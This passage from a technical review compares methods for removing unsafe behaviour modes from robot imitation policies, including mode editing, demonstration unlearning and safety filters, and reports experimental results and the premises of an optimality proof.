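Wang and colleagues edited diffusion policies for four simulated tasks, making each mode the wanted one in turn. They compared MoRE with CPL, which learns from preferences between trajectories, and with DynaGuide, which steers the denoising at run time and made the policy 8.5 times slower. Each cell gives the percentage of runs completed in the wanted mode, then the percentage completed in any mode:

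| Task | Original | CPL | DynaGuide | MoRE | Filtered retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block, 2 modes | 50 / 100 | 90 / 94 | 50 / 100 | 98 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Wall, 2 modes | 37 / 74 | 51 / 53 | 70 / 71 | 81 / 81 | 78 / 78 |
| Pillars, 4 modes | 22 / 86 | 50 / 57 | 34 / 62 | 72 / 81 | 73 / 75 |
| Walking robot, 2 modes | 50 / 100 | 68 / 81 | 50 / 100 | 84 / 85 | 100 / 100 |

The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 44 percentage points across eight simulated and real tasks, but that figure matches the average for these four simulated tasks alone. When the test treats each of two modes as the wanted one in turn, the original policy's average score must be half its completion rate, even if it always goes left.

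MoRE matched retraining on the two pushing tasks with obstacles. It did worse with the walking robot because the edit damaged the policy's skill, and the robot failed to reach the goal in 15% of runs.

In Wang and colleagues' walking-robot task, the edit needed both losses. With the retain loss alone, the robot reached the goal in every run, but by the wanted route in only 49% of runs. With the redirect loss alone, it completed 53% of runs, and only 27% by the wanted route.

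A policy can be edited without the original demonstrations. For the T-shaped block, Wang and colleagues also edited the policy using 100 labelled runs of the policy itself, and it then succeeded in 88% of runs. Recording these runs for a dangerous mode means letting the robot perform that mode, preferably with a dummy object.

For safety, the runs that the robot completes in an unwanted mode matter more than the success rate. These are the difference between the two numbers in each cell, and they become much more common with π0.5:

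| π0.5 task | Original: wanted / unwanted | MoRE: wanted / unwanted | Filtered retraining: wanted / unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 1 of 2 modes wanted | 41 / 41 | 72 / 7 | 82 / 0 |
| Pillars, 1 of 4 wanted | 21 / 62 | 59 / 28 | 81 / 2 |
| Pillars, 2 of 4 wanted | 41 / 41 | 70 / 18 | 72 / 2 |
| Pillars, 3 of 4 wanted | 62 / 21 | 72 / 11 | 75 / 1 |

When two routes were acceptable, MoRE succeeded almost as often as retraining, but the robot still took a forbidden route in 18% of runs with MoRE and 2% after retraining.

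On a real arm, the edited diffusion policies had to place a knife, place a bottle or move a block around an obstacle. They succeeded in 118 of 130 trials and never completed a task in an unwanted mode. The edited π0.5 had to hand a knife to a person handle-first. It did so in 12 of 20 trials, failed to complete the handover in five, and passed the knife blade-first in the other three. With only 20 trials, the true blade-first rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The same procedure with the labels swapped produced a policy that passed the knife blade-first in 16 of 20 trials, so a labelling error could make the robot more dangerous.

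### Forgetting the data and losing the behaviour

Demonstration unlearning aims to make a trained policy behave as if it had never seen certain demonstrations. People may request this after withdrawing consent, but it also looks like a way to remove an unsafe mode. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, examined whether unlearning demonstrations is the same as removing an unsafe mode.

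Their robot arm had to carry a cup to a target. Of the 130 demonstrations, 30 taught it to release the cup in the wrong place, which knocks over the target object. Li and colleagues compared a policy retrained on the other 100 demonstrations with three edits of the original policy. The redirect edit pulls its actions towards those of good demonstrations in similar states, at the point where good and bad demonstrations separate. It belongs to the same family as MoRE but is not the same method. Gradient ascent increases the policy's loss on the bad demonstrations. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the good ones. They tested π0.5 and ACT, the chunk-predicting policy from the section on filtering whole chunks. Raters who did not know which policy they were watching counted the successes in 20 trials:

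| Policy | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 5 | 2 |
| Redirect edit | 18 | 17 |
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | 9 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 8 |
| Retrained on the 100 good demonstrations | 20 | 19 |

Li and colleagues then checked whether the edited policies still carried traces of the bad demonstrations. They used a membership attack, which uses the policy's loss to infer whether a demonstration was in the training data. A score of 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing. The attack scored about 0.64 on retrained ACT policies, rather than 0.5, because it had few demonstrations to compare. It scored 1.00 on the redirected policy, the same as before the edit. The edit had almost stopped the arm from knocking the target over, but it had not removed the traces of the bad demonstrations.

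The reverse also happened with the first ACT policy, where gradient ascent lowered the attack score to that of a retrained policy but moved the actions further from the retrained policy's actions. This did not recur with two other training seeds. For a diffusion policy that pushes the T-shaped block, ascent raised the loss on the unwanted demonstrations by 40% to 78%, but task success rose by only 1.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A high loss on the unwanted demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour has gone. In a further comparison of 14 unlearning methods on simulated tasks, 13 removed at least 68% of the policy's task success.

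Fine-tuning did as well as redirecting on π0.5 but much worse on ACT. Wang and colleagues tested the retain loss by itself only on the walking robot, so their results do not show how much the redirect loss adds on π0.5. Plain fine-tuning is worth trying first if a team has enough good demonstrations.

In the hardware comparison, Li and colleagues ran all trials of one policy before moving on to the next, so changes in the setup over time could have affected the results. The redirect edit needs a stretch of the task that good and bad demonstrations share. When the unwanted demonstrations were mirror images of good ones from start to finish, only 3.65% of their frames were suitable for editing, below the 5% minimum that Li and colleagues had set in advance.

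*VLA-Forget* (2026), by Ranjan and Polyzou, applies unlearning to large vision-language-action models and compares the results of editing different parts of the network. Editing only the part that connects vision to language gave a task-success score of 75 and a safety-violation score of 15. Editing the vision encoder and the language model as well raised task success to 78 and lowered violations to 5. Without the term that preserves the remaining skills, violations fell to 4, but task success fell to 64. Li and colleagues point out that earlier unlearning work, including *VLA-Forget*, did not test the removal of specific demonstrations on a real robot.

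### Why a perfect filter need not cost performance

Engineers can also keep the filter and train the policy to work with it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the right filter does not lower the best performance a safe robot can achieve. They treat the filter as part of the world in which a reinforcement-learning policy collects its rewards. Apart from technical conditions on the sets and functions involved, the result rests on these premises:

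| Premise | How a real system can break it |
|---|---|
| Every training run starts in the safe set. | The robot starts with the sweets already sliding. |
| Rewards are bounded, and the rewards, the dynamics and the filter do not change over time. | The bags change, or the filter adapts its threshold during a run. |
| The filter's action keeps the robot in the safe set whatever happens by chance. | A learned critic accepts some unsafe actions. |
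| The filter never changes a safe action. | A threshold above zero, or a barrier constraint, blocks some safe actions. |
| The learning algorithm comes close to the best policy in the filtered world. | Training a neural network may end at a poor policy. |

The reasoning has two halves. Whatever a policy proposes, the robot only executes safe actions, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy. And the best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so it earns exactly as much with the filter as without it. Therefore

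$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\text{filtered}}(s) \;=\; \max_{\pi\ \text{safe}} V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best filtered policy, the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. An unsafe policy could still earn more, for example by cutting a corner through a forbidden area.

The theorem shows that a good policy exists under the filter, but it gives no lower bound on how well a given policy will perform. It does not cover a frozen imitation policy, which never learns from the filter's effects. In the five-state bag task, a filter with a threshold of zero is perfect, yet a frozen policy that always grasps the closed end never finishes. A policy that grasped the open end would pass the same filter without correction, but nothing leads the frozen policy to choose that grasp.

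In simulated driving tasks, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training with a filter that simulated each proposed action followed by a stop. A filter that relied on a learned critic allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. The final policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

### What a policy gains from training with the filter

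*FAITH*, whose harm-limiting filter is described in the section on optimisation, also tests a policy that does not learn from the filter's corrections. On the task of driving in circles, the average reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0, though it varied widely between training runs, and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. A new policy trained with the finished filter did nearly as well as the original policy and filter, so a team can reuse one filter for several policies.

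Filtering does not always degrade a frozen policy this much. In a test where a simulated humanoid had to walk without entering protected areas, the policy trained with the filter stayed safe in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. A frozen walking policy with a barrier function kept the same share of the reward and stayed safe in 99.71% of runs. The barrier function adjusted only the commanded walking velocity, and the policy had learned to follow many velocities. Zhang and colleagues say their own controller has no formal guarantee, because the critic and the filter are learned approximations.

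*Turning Safety into Competence*, the September 2026 paper on training with the filter in place, gives the clearest comparison. In one of its simulated games, a four-legged robot has to reach a line while another tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Four policies learned by other safe-learning methods without the filter, and the researchers then tested each with and without the filter:

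| Training method | Wins without → with filter | Safe games without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the run at a violation | 68% → 46% | 70% → 69% |
| Penalty for violations | 51% → 42% | 69% → 77% |
| Limit on expected violations (CPO) | 22% → 31% | 47% → 71% |
| Adaptive penalty (Lagrangian) | 63% → 50% | 68% → 76% |
| Trained with the filter | 78% (with filter) | 88% (with filter) |

Adding the filter after training made three of the four policies win less often, and one of those three became no safer. In a symmetric version of the game, the filter raised every policy's share of safe games by up to 22 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7 points. The researchers explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often. Even the policy trained with the filter broke a safety rule in about one game in eight, so this filter is far from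 the perfect one in the theorem.

The policies in these three papers all learned by trial and error from a reward in a fast simulator, and none of them is generative. A diffusion policy for the bag has neither a reward nor an accurate simulator of sliding sweets. People could instead record new demonstrations while the filter is running, so that the data show how to continue after a correction, but none of the three papers tests this.

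### How a suppressed mode can return

An edited or retrained policy needs no critic or search at run time, but its safety is not certified. Wang and colleagues say that MoRE controls modes and is not a certified safety layer. Even after retraining, π0.5 still took a forbidden route in 1% to 2% of runs with the pillars.

The unsafe mode can also survive in states that the edit did not reach. After Li and colleagues applied their redirect edit, the policy's loss on the bad demonstrations matched that of a retrained policy around the point where good and bad demonstrations separate, a region covering 8.6% of the frames. In the final part of the task, the edited policy still fit the bad demonstrations almost as well as before. MoRE's gate deliberately leaves out later samples. If someone bumps the arm so that the gripper ends up on the closed end of the bag, an edited policy may therefore lift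 the bag just as the original did.

Testing from only a few starting positions can miss an unsafe mode. Before any edit, π0.5 knocked over the target or otherwise failed in 18 of 20 trials, but it succeeded from two cup positions, so a test using only those positions would have shown no failures.

### The filter as a check on the edit

Keeping a filter over the edited policy guards against these cases. Suppose the edited policy still offers the knife blade-first in 15% of handovers, and the filter misses 5% of these. If the filter's misses are independent of the edit's failures, about 0.75% of handovers remain dangerous. The filter also intervenes less often than it would without the edit, so it causes fewer stalls and pushes the policy into unfamiliar states less often.

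The filter's intervention rate helps to show whether the edit worked. Let $r$ be the share of trials in which the filter objects at least once, $d$ the share of unsafe-mode trials that it detects, and $f$ the share of safe-mode trials in which it objects needlessly. The share $u$ of trials in which the policy chooses the unsafe mode is then

$$u = \frac{r - f}{d - f}.$$

With $d = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, an intervention rate of 62% before the edit means that the policy chose the unsafe mode in about 61% of trials. If the rate is 14% after the edit, the policy still chooses that mode in about 5% of trials, and most of the remaining interventions are false alarms. The rate would be 10% even if the edit had removed the mode completely, so a rate of 14% does not mean that the edit largely failed.

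The comparison should use the same starting arrangements before and after the edit and count proposed actions rather than executed ones. The edit can also change the values of $d$ and $f$. LatentCBF's critic, for example, was trained partly on the motions of the policy it was protecting, and an edited policy moves differently. If the critic scores the new motions too high, the intervention rate falls even though the danger remains. Someone should therefore watch a sample of the trials in which the filter did not intervene and label the mode by hand.

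After deployment, a rising intervention rate can mean that the suppressed mode has returned or that the robot is encountering conditions its training did not cover. Logs of the policy's proposed actions help distinguish the two. If they show the old grasp again, engineers can label those recordings and use them for the next edit.
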